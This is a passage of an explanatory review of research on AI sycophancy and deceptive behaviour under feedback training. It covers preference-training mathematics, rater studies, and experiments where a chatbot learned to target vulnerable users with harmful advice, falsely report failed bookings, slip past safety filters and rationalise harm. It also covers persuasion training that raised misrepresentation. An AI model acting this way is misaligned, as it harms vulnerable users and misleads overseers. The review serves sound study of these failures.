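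Suppose the base model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it the other 70%, and the reward is ln 1.5 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. At β = 1, agreeing answers get a weight of 1.5 and corrections a weight of 1, so the share of agreeing answers rises to 0.3 × 1.5 / (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 1), or 39%. At β = 5, the weight of an agreeing answer is 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and the share is 76%.

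| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if raters prefer agreement 60% of the time | Agreement if raters prefer correction 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 2 | 49% | 16% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Raters chose the agreeing answer in only 60% of comparisons, but the model can end up agreeing almost every time. The last column shows that the same process makes a model less sycophantic if raters slightly prefer being corrected.

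Shapira and colleagues proved that training changes the rate of any behaviour by the covariance between that behaviour and the weight e^(βr), divided by Z. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and both it and Z are calculated over the base model's answers. In the example at β = 1, Z is 1.15 and the covariance is 0.45 − 0.3 × 1.15, or 0.105. Dividing 0.105 by 1.15 gives 0.091, the increase of 9 percentage points from 30% to 39%.

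When training is weak, this reduces to a comparison of averages. If p is the base model's rate of agreement, the change is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of corrections)

Sycophancy therefore rises if agreeing answers earn more reward on average (the mean-gap condition). In the example, this gives a rise of 8.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact figure. Because of the factor p × (1 − p), a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs has little sycophancy to amplify. If the base rate were 2% instead of 30%, the sycophancy rate would rise to only 3% at β = 1. But it would still reach 13% at β = 5, so a low starting rate isn't much protection against strong training.

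Comparing average rewards can also give the wrong prediction when training is strong, because the exponential weight favours exceptional answers. Suppose that every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth is excellent and has a reward of 3. Agreement has the higher mean reward, 1 against 0.3. If 30% of answers agree before training, that share rises to 34% at β = 0.5 but falls to 7% at β = 2, because the excellent corrections then make up most of the answers.

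Even if raters usually prefer agreement, weak training on their preferences can reduce sycophancy. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, but the rest are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of all comparisons. But losing 99% of the time means a reward 4.6 points below a correction's, which is enough to pull the mean reward of agreeing answers slightly below that of corrections. Someone auditing preference data would therefore need to check how lopsided the comparisons are as well as which side wins more of them.

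### Evidence that raters reward agreement

Researchers had doubts about raters' judgments well before the GPT-4o update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Sharma and colleagues studied five AI assistants for answers that matched the user's views, gave way to the user's claims about facts or repeated the user's mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also examined preference data and, according to Shapira and colleagues, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for its truthfulness and other qualities. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF could make models better at convincing raters that wrong answers were right. In that case, raters may want the truth but fail to recognise it, so asking them to value accuracy more would not be enough.

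Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder to the user, or may share the user's mistake and think the answer is correct. They conjecture that the second problem is worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. ChatGPT users do this when they give a thumbs-up. Hired raters who judge other people's conversations are less likely to share each user's misconception, though their working conditions can bias their ratings in other ways. Nobody seems to have tested the conjecture, but if it is right, thumbs data are an especially risky source of rewards.

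Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. In another version, the user challenges a correct answer and asks whether the model is sure. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all 128 with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement earned the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

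These figures may overstate the preference for agreement itself. The researchers instructed the model to support the user in one set of answers and to put accuracy first in the other. They did not control for length or tone, so the supportive answers may have scored higher because they sounded warmer or more confident. Some prompts are also odd tests of sycophancy, such as one that asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

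On the remaining prompts, corrections usually earned more reward, so training on these rewards should make a model less sycophantic there. In a second test, the researchers sampled several answers from another model and kept the one with the highest reward, which optimises for reward without retraining the model. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had earned more and fell on the others, as predicted. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

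### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀), where m₁ is the average weight e^(βr) of the base model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the average weight of its corrections. If corrections have the higher average weight, the penalty is zero.

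In the worked example, the penalty is ln 1.5, which equals the advantage that raters gave to agreement. Both kinds of answer then have the same reward, so the model keeps agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time, however strong the training is. The resulting model is as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits. The penalty stops training from amplifying the base model's sycophancy but doesn't reduce it, and 30% is still a lot. A developer who wanted less would need a larger penalty.

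The harder problem is building the program that the penalty needs, which must detect when a user holds a false belief and when an answer endorses it. People often only hint at what they believe, and an answer can support a belief by leaving something out. If the program makes predictable mistakes, training will reinforce answers that exploit them. A model might learn to endorse a belief in wording that the program misses, and users would also find that endorsement harder to notice. For personal advice, it may not even be clear which beliefs are false.

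The researchers did not train a model with their penalty. They cite a 2024 study by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar measure of agreement when choosing among several sampled answers reduced sycophancy. It has not yet been shown that the smallest penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Raters may not be responsible for most sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. One of its three tests describes a user's background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored the user's views would agree with the user about half the time.

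| Model | Base model | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

All three models already echoed users before preference training. Across the three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, and lowered it in most of the others. The largest late increase in the table, for OLMo 3, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does not directly use human approval.

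These results fit the mathematics, which predicts an increase in sycophancy only where agreement earns more reward. Yang and colleagues also looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that corresponds to sycophancy. In all three families, the preferred answers in the preference data matched this pattern more closely than the rejected ones. The preference data therefore leaned towards agreement, but so did the demonstrations, and the models saw 7 to 43 times as many demonstrations as preference examples.

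Many of those demonstrations came from larger models that had been through preference training, so they may have carried over the human preference for agreement. The study also can't show what happens in much larger commercial models. OpenAI compared two versions of GPT-4o and found the newer one noticeably more sycophantic, so later training can evidently make the problem worse, even if much of it was there from the start.

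### Why people like sycophantic advice, and what it does to them

For GPT-4o, the people rating the answers were also the people relying on them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on advice questions, descriptions of harmful acts and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. For 2,000 of the Reddit posts, the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

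The technology news site The Decoder describes one case in which someone left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

In three experiments with 2,405 people, Cheng and colleagues compared AI responses that affirmed the user with ones that disapproved. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote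 to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic responses apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people want to see themselves as decent, and that a sycophantic answer lets them do so without changing anything. Participants also failed to recognise the flattery, and often called the sycophantic AI fair, honest or objective. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect. In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Participants thought less of the same reply when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

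The main weakness of these experiments is that every participant received advice, and none of it was neutral. The disapproving AI may have made people more willing to apologise. If so, the difference between the groups doesn't show that sycophantic advice left anyone worse off than no advice would have. The researchers considered using neutral answers but found that people often took them as approval.

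Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, did include a condition without AI, and their results are more reassuring. About 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how to invest. They first said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions without AI and others after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. In these chats, 62% of the considerations the chatbots raised supported the user's leaning. The chats still narrowed the gap between people leaning in opposite directions by about a fifth, though it should have widened if people had taken the chatbots' points at face value. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the gap to widen.

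A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the gap stayed about as wide as it was without a chat. The extra sycophancy mainly cancelled out the benefit of the advice. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learn something useful from even a biased adviser, and that regular users discount the flattery they expect. In line with this, choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less.

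The difference between the two studies may be due to what was at stake. Someone deciding how to invest a small sum has little reason to feel defensive, whereas someone who has fallen out with a friend may badly want to hear that the friend was at fault. The ordinary chatbots in the second study also raised many opposing points, while the sycophantic AI in the first was set up to take the user's side.

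The studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether people want sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer agreement to disapproval but not want more agreement than chatbots already provide. But the users in OpenAI's A/B test apparently liked the version the company later withdrew, so companies can't count on users to reject excessive flattery in a short trial. An average rating can also hide manipulation aimed at a small minority of users.

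### How current models score

Older tests of the kind that Sharma and colleagues used now find little sycophancy. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), leading models scored so low on them that the tests could not show whether a new method helped. Broader tests still detect it. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, with no significant trend since 2024.

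*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations where another AI played a user who argues, insists or appeals for sympathy over five messages. A separate AI judge read each conversation. With an ordinary system prompt, the rate of sycophancy in the 390 conversations designed to test for it ranged from 26.2% (Grok 4.6) to 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash). The most common fault was giving in to a user who offered no new evidence. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would miss nearly all of them.

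These rates don't show how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be difficult. They made two versions of each scenario, tested both on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, and kept the version it failed. If it failed both or neither, they chose one at random. About two-thirds of the failures were mild, such as a sentence of undeserved praise in otherwise sound advice.

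Instructions can reduce sycophancy a great deal. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to prioritise accuracy, Gemini's rate fell to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But the models also became colder. In 110 conversations that tested whether a model acknowledged what the user was going through, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9% to 15.5%. A third prompt asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. It reduced sycophancy by about half or more in the four models tested, without making them colder:

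| Model | Sycophancy with the ordinary prompt | Sycophancy with the balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

The researchers adjusted the balanced prompt until it scored well under their own rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The same coldness could appear in a model trained with an agreement penalty. If the program that detects agreement mistakes sympathy for endorsement, the model will learn to withhold both. Pulipaka and colleagues similarly advise against using their judge as a reward, since a model could learn to satisfy it without becoming more honest or considerate.

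## Chatbots trained on the reactions of simulated people

OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, so nobody found out what further training on thumbs-up ratings would have done. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had already tested something similar on a small scale, by training a chatbot to win approval from other language models playing users. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training but was far weaker than today's leading models. It learned to give dangerous advice to the few simulated users who rewarded such advice, and sound advice to everyone else.

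### Four settings and a training loop

The study had four settings, each with its own kind of user:

| Setting | The user's situation | What the user rated highly | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels drawn to a harmful habit | Approval of the habit | To encourage it |
| Booking help | Wants a booking, but the booking tool always fails | Not hearing about the failure | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
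| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | The conversation after trying it and enjoying it | To play down the risks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals their politics | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 130,000 opening situations, so no training run had to use the same one twice. In each round, the chatbot held thousands of conversations, and a model playing the user rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups and repeated the process with the updated version until the ratings stopped rising.

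The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), is named after the two psychologists behind the survival-rate example. Unlike the usual form of RLHF, it can learn from single answers that someone liked or disliked. This suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users rarely see two answers side by side.

Nobody instructed the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and training could find better-rated replies only through random variation in the chatbot's own writing. Before this training, the chatbot almost always gave sound advice, with some lapses in the advice-on-actions setting. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

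In one therapy conversation, a chef who had quit heroin after an overdose was expecting a food critic and wondered about taking a small hit. The trained chatbot called this a great idea. It also told a pharmacist with a gambling problem how to take medicine from work and sell it without anyone noticing. In the advice setting, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection, and the chatbot suggested taking a break because the patient felt so well.

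The booking chatbot received an error message that the user couldn't see. Sometimes it claimed to have made the booking. At other times it raised doubts about the trip or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. Even a chatbot trained only to give advice on actions consistently made false claims about bookings when used in that setting.

### Recognising the vulnerable 2%

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic for therapy, since many people who ask for help with a habit want it. They ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Vulnerable users, whose approval a chatbot could win by harmful means, still rated it highly for encouraging the habit. The others preferred replies that were compassionate but set limits.

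The chatbot also received notes on each user's age, job, history and character traits, similar to the memory feature of some commercial chatbots. The notes on vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on other users suggested independence.

Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful habits, while treating the other 98% properly. In one comparison, the researchers gave it two versions of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, changing only the character traits in the notes. The chatbot told the Mateo who was receptive to feedback to explore the causes of his anger. It told the Mateo who believed its advice was infallible that his staff were weak and should fear him, and that his wife should be more submissive.

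Some invented ratings help explain why such a small group can have this effect. Suppose that an encouraging reply earns 9 points from a vulnerable user and 2 from anyone else, while a responsible reply earns 4 and 8. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average ratings are:

| How the chatbot replies | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | 2.14 |
| Replies responsibly to everyone | 7.92 |
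| Encourages only vulnerable users | 8.02 |

Targeting vulnerable users with encouragement scores highest on average, by only a tenth of a point. But the chatbot is trained on individual conversations, and in each one with a vulnerable user, the encouraging reply scores 5 points higher. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, encouragement would score higher on average only if more than 55% of users were vulnerable.

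The share of vulnerable users made almost no difference to how often the chatbot harmed them. A shorter post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of vulnerable users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even though little of its training text mentions the city. Similarly, on this view, a chatbot with 100 million users would have plenty of examples to learn from even if far fewer than 2% of them were vulnerable.

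The label "gullible" might make the task too easy, so Williams and colleagues tried weaker clues, this time with half of the users vulnerable. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and the chatbot learned the difference faster than it had learned to recognise gullibility. In another, the chatbot had no notes and had to rely on subtle differences in the user's first message. It struggled when it had to respond to that message alone, but not when the conversation had a second turn.

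In the hardest version, conversations with both groups opened identically, so the chatbot had to infer from the rest of the conversation which group a user belonged to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with other users. Because it had less information about users, it spared some vulnerable ones but behaved harmfully towards other people it would otherwise have treated well.

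### Scores on standard tests

The researchers gave the trained chatbots three public tests. The first asks quiz questions and measures how far accuracy changes when the user suggests or rejects an answer. The second asks for feedback on an argument, a poem or a solution to a maths problem, and measures whether the feedback changes when users say that they wrote it or like it. The third has the model complete each of 400 sentences 25 times, and reports how often at least one completion is toxic. Williams and colleagues combined the results into these scores, where higher is worse:

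| Training | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on ratings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking help | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
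| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The chatbot that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than before training, and the one that lied about bookings scored exactly the same as before. Scores did rise somewhat after training on political questions, and after therapy training in which every user was vulnerable.

The tests contain no notes about gullible users, so the targeted behaviour has little chance to appear. A reader of the researchers' post suggested adding such notes to the prompt. The researchers guessed that the scores would then be much worse, and said they would try it.

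### Two remedies that backfired

As a first remedy, the researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training, taken from two public collections of human judgements about which answers are helpful and harmless. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but they greatly improved the test scores, as the fourth row of the table shows. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the chatbot had become safer than the original.

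The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the best-rated ones before the chatbot learned from them. The researchers tried several versions, including one with a written set of principles, one that graded harm on a five-point scale, and one that used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version solved the problem.

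In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but taught it to discourage users from booking. One user wanted a film festival pass and had wondered whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. A user would eventually discover that a booking was false, but might never realise that this advice hid a fault. The filter often missed such replies, although the researchers had told it that hiding errors counted as deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared this to whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward manipulation after the filter has removed one form of it.

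The filter failed differently in therapy talk and political questions, where it caught most of the harmful replies but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. According to the researchers' post, the chatbot extrapolated from milder examples. If slightly indulgent replies consistently earn better ratings than slightly firmer ones, training pushes the chatbot towards indulgence, and its replies can become much more indulgent than any the filter let through. By the end, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. The same filter could therefore have blocked most of these replies before they reached a user, and a developer watching its rejection rate rise would have had warning of the problem.

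Removing harmful examples may therefore not be enough to make a set of ratings safe. Developers would also have to check whether the remaining harmless examples consistently lean in one direction, which is much harder to detect.

### Reasoning that justified the advice

Williams and colleagues also asked the trained therapy chatbot to write out its reasoning before each reply. They were looking for signs of deliberate manipulation, and found some. In one case, a woman was easily influenced, and the chatbot planned to use this to persuade her to buy a handbag that cost more than her monthly rent.

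More often, the chatbot's reasoning described the harmful advice as good for the user. Pedro, a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, was afraid he would lose his job because he was exhausted. The chatbot reasoned that its duty was to help him feel worthy and hopeful, that the drug was the key to this, and that it should not mention the drawbacks. This is deceptive altruism in the behavioural sense, because the chatbot described itself as caring while giving advice that would harm him.

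The researchers then invented a user for whom no such justification was possible. According to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain he would die painfully if he took methamphetamine. The chatbot still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts, once reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". Yet when the researchers asked it in general terms whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it said no.

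The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. The training rewarded only the replies and never included written reasoning, so the distortion was a side effect. The reasoning may not show how the chatbot chose its replies, because written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produces an answer. The chatbot's explanations were also too vague to study without an extreme prompt that repeatedly asked it to question its own motives. By asking for deep motives, that prompt may well have produced some of the more sinister ones.

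### Competing for customers, voters and readers

The simulated users in the therapy conversations were told to reward bad advice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested a less leading set-up, in which the simulated people just chose between two messages and the models were told to stay truthful. The title refers to competing successfully at the expense of safe and honest behaviour.

The researchers used two models of about the same size as the chatbot in the earlier study, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the sales task, a model wrote a pitch based on a real product description from Amazon. In the election task, it wrote a short speech based on a congressional candidate's biography. In the social media task, it wrote a post based on a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who read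 two messages, gave their thoughts and picked a product to buy, a candidate to vote for or a post to like.

El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and ignores the losing message. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict what all 20 audience members thought of the two messages. This might teach the model which parts of a message worked, whereas the audience's choice shows only which message won.

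To measure success, the researchers set each trained model against its untrained version, so that 50% would be a tie. GPT-4o then checked the messages for faults. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
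| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Faults became more common in every row except the last. Populist language in the speeches also increased, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts that encouraged dangerous or illegal acts became slightly more common for both models but remained below 2%. Rejection fine-tuning produced broadly similar results, including the fall in disinformation in Llama's social media posts.

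The paper's headline figures sound more dramatic. They pair a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and engagement figures are how far win rates exceeded 50%, not extra purchases or likes. The 14.0% is the relative increase in Llama's share of deceptive pitches, which rose from 2.3% to 2.6%, or from about 23 to 27 out of 1,024. The 6.3% and 14.0% figures come from different Llama runs, the first with rejection fine-tuning and the second with text feedback. For elections, the paper pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation.

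"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked only whether a message contained numbers or quantitative claims that were missing from the source. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. This is a real error, but the check would miss a false story with no figures. The misrepresentation check was broader, covering any unfair or deceptive business practice in a pitch. It caught a claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not say.

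Such inventions may be mistakes rather than attempts to mislead. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a later study of training for persuasion, looks for the source of fabrications and separates deception from hallucination, in which a model fills a gap with something false. If training rewards vivid detail, a model may add details it wasn't given. The customer is misinformed either way, but the remedy could differ. For example, a fuller product description might prevent a guess about the material without removing an incentive to lie.

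The false claims can't explain most of the success in sales. Llama won 55.9% of its contests, but the check detected misrepresentations in only 2.6% of its pitches. Most winning pitches must have appealed to the audience for other reasons, such as livelier wording, so a seller should lose few sales by removing the deceptive ones. El and Zou suggest using checks of this kind during training, but the booking experiment shows that a model can respond to a filter by misbehaving in a subtler way.

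### Do the results depend on the simulation?

Part of the first study is close to circular, because Williams and colleagues instructed some simulated users to reward harmful encouragement, and the chatbot learned to encourage harm. The booking tool always failed, and simulated users who took a harmful action always enjoyed it. The researchers admit that these features are unrealistic. They argue that they needed to show only that manipulation can emerge, and that a small minority of real users who reward it would be enough for that to happen. The chatbot's ability to find such users is the more informative result, because it was not part of the simulated users' instructions.

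El and Zou repeated their simulation with a second audience. The original audience was based on short biographies, including those of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. The second was based on profiles that gave only age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again increased. But disinformation in the election speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts fell slightly. The evidence that training increases deceptive selling and populism is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases disinformation.

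In the second check, El and Zou showed real people pairs of product descriptions, written by Llama before and after training with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. The reported significance overstates how certain this result is, because it treats all 925 choices as independent although they came from 38 people and 49 products. Participants also spent no money and received no product. Real customers can return a watch case that isn't silicone and leave a bad review, which might teach a model to be more accurate.

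The effects also vary with the model, as Llama's social media posts show. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small chatbot. An alternative training method gave similar results but was slower and less reliable. Conversations of up to ten turns made training unstable, and harm wasn't significantly greater than with one or two turns. The researchers expect better methods to make manipulation more effective, but they didn't test this.

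Nobody seems to have directly replicated either study on a leading model from 2026. Such a model would probably be better at recognising vulnerable people from what they write, but it would also have had more thorough safety training. It is hard to guess which would matter more.

### Feedback from real users

Training a chatbot on real people's reactions to dangerous advice would be expensive and hard to justify ethically, so Williams and colleagues point to real-world cases instead. The best-known cases they found of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the only platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their results, but companion chatbots may also attract more vulnerable people, and the researchers had no access to the training behind those conversations.

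Feedback from real users appears to reward much milder behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on a million conversations with the assistant Meta AI to predict whether a user would react to a message with a "love" emoji. Users had done so in 10% of the conversations. The messages they loved tended to encourage the user, end the conversation on a positive note, or give factual answers that seemed correct. The reward model gave high scores to warm, emotional language and often to farewells, but it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

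A chatbot trained too heavily on this signal might become gushing or say goodbye too soon. These faults are much less serious than recommending heroin, but the reward model's scores don't depend on factual accuracy, which would be a problem for anyone who used it to judge advice. The high-scoring messages reflect what pleased users in general, so they can't show what a small group of vulnerable users would have rewarded.

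## Deceptive altruism: false concessions, broken alliances and overstated generosity

The therapy chatbot that recommended methamphetamine and presented this as care had learned its deceptive altruism from ratings. An AI system might also learn such behaviour from human behavioural data, because people fake generosity too. It might also develop the behaviour without copying anyone, if appearing generous earns more reward than being generous.

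### People who prefer not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, asked whether people who share money care about the result or about how they look. In their simplified dictator game, one player, the dictator, decided what both players got. In the basic version, the dictator could choose $6 for themselves and $1 for the other player, or $5 each (payoffs from Spiekermann, 2013, *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*). About 74% chose the equal split, even though they would never learn who the other player was.

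In a second version, the dictators again chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but they didn't know how much each choice would give the other player. There was an even chance that the payoffs were the same as before. Otherwise the other player's payoffs were swapped, so that taking $6 also gave the other player $5. Dictators could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Of the dictators, 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and found the original payoffs, only 25% took the $6.

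Someone who cared only about how much each player received would always click, because the information is free and might show that the $6 option is better for both. Dana and colleagues conclude that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another version, with two dictators and one recipient, in which the unfair result happened only if both dictators chose it. Each dictator was much more likely to choose it under this rule.

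Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the effect in a double-blind experiment, reported in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined similar experiments with 6,531 participants in total. About 40% avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when they received it automatically.

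However, Spiekermann suggests that some people sincerely believe fairness demands less of them when they are unsure of the consequences, rather than using ignorance as an excuse. That belief doesn't explain the results of another experiment Spiekermann describes, in which Ockenfels and Werner had 701 members of the public share either €1,000 or €3,000 with a stranger. When the stranger would never learn the total, 7.6% of people with €3,000 gave exactly €500, as if they were splitting €1,000 equally. When the stranger would learn it, only 2.6% did. So some people deliberately fake generosity, although they were a small minority in this experiment.

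### Do language models look away too?

In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested four language models for strategic ignorance. Each model decided whether to launch a system, such as one for healthcare or fraud detection, and could first inspect evidence about a possible fault. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150, and cancelling scored 0.

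When inspection was free and created no obligations, all four models inspected every time. If models avoided knowledge to escape responsibility, they should have inspected less often once finding a fault meant having to fix it. This duty alone did little to deter most of the models, reducing inspection to 86% for OpenAI's o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the duty came with a possible delay or cancellation, o3's rate fell to 40%, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 still inspected every time.

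Cost mattered far more. When inspection cost 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3. Skipping an expensive inspection can be sensible. If every fault would cause a failure and inspection always finds the fault, inspecting saves 150 points when there is one, so at a cost of 60 points it is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 40%.

The models explained their choices almost entirely in these terms, but they didn't follow the arithmetic closely. In the main experiment, raising the chance of a fault from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Their explanations were therefore a poor guide to what influenced their choices, but an AI judge found no case in which a model skipped the evidence to stay ignorant.

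Some models' behaviour after inspecting looks more like the human pattern. They sometimes chose a partial fix, and the judge classed 94% of o3's explanations for these fixes and 91% of GPT-5.5's as performative, meaning that the model acknowledged the problem without resolving it. These labels were less reliable than those for the first decision. The points were also worth nothing to the models, whereas the human dictators kept their extra dollar.

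### Feigned interest in a haggling game

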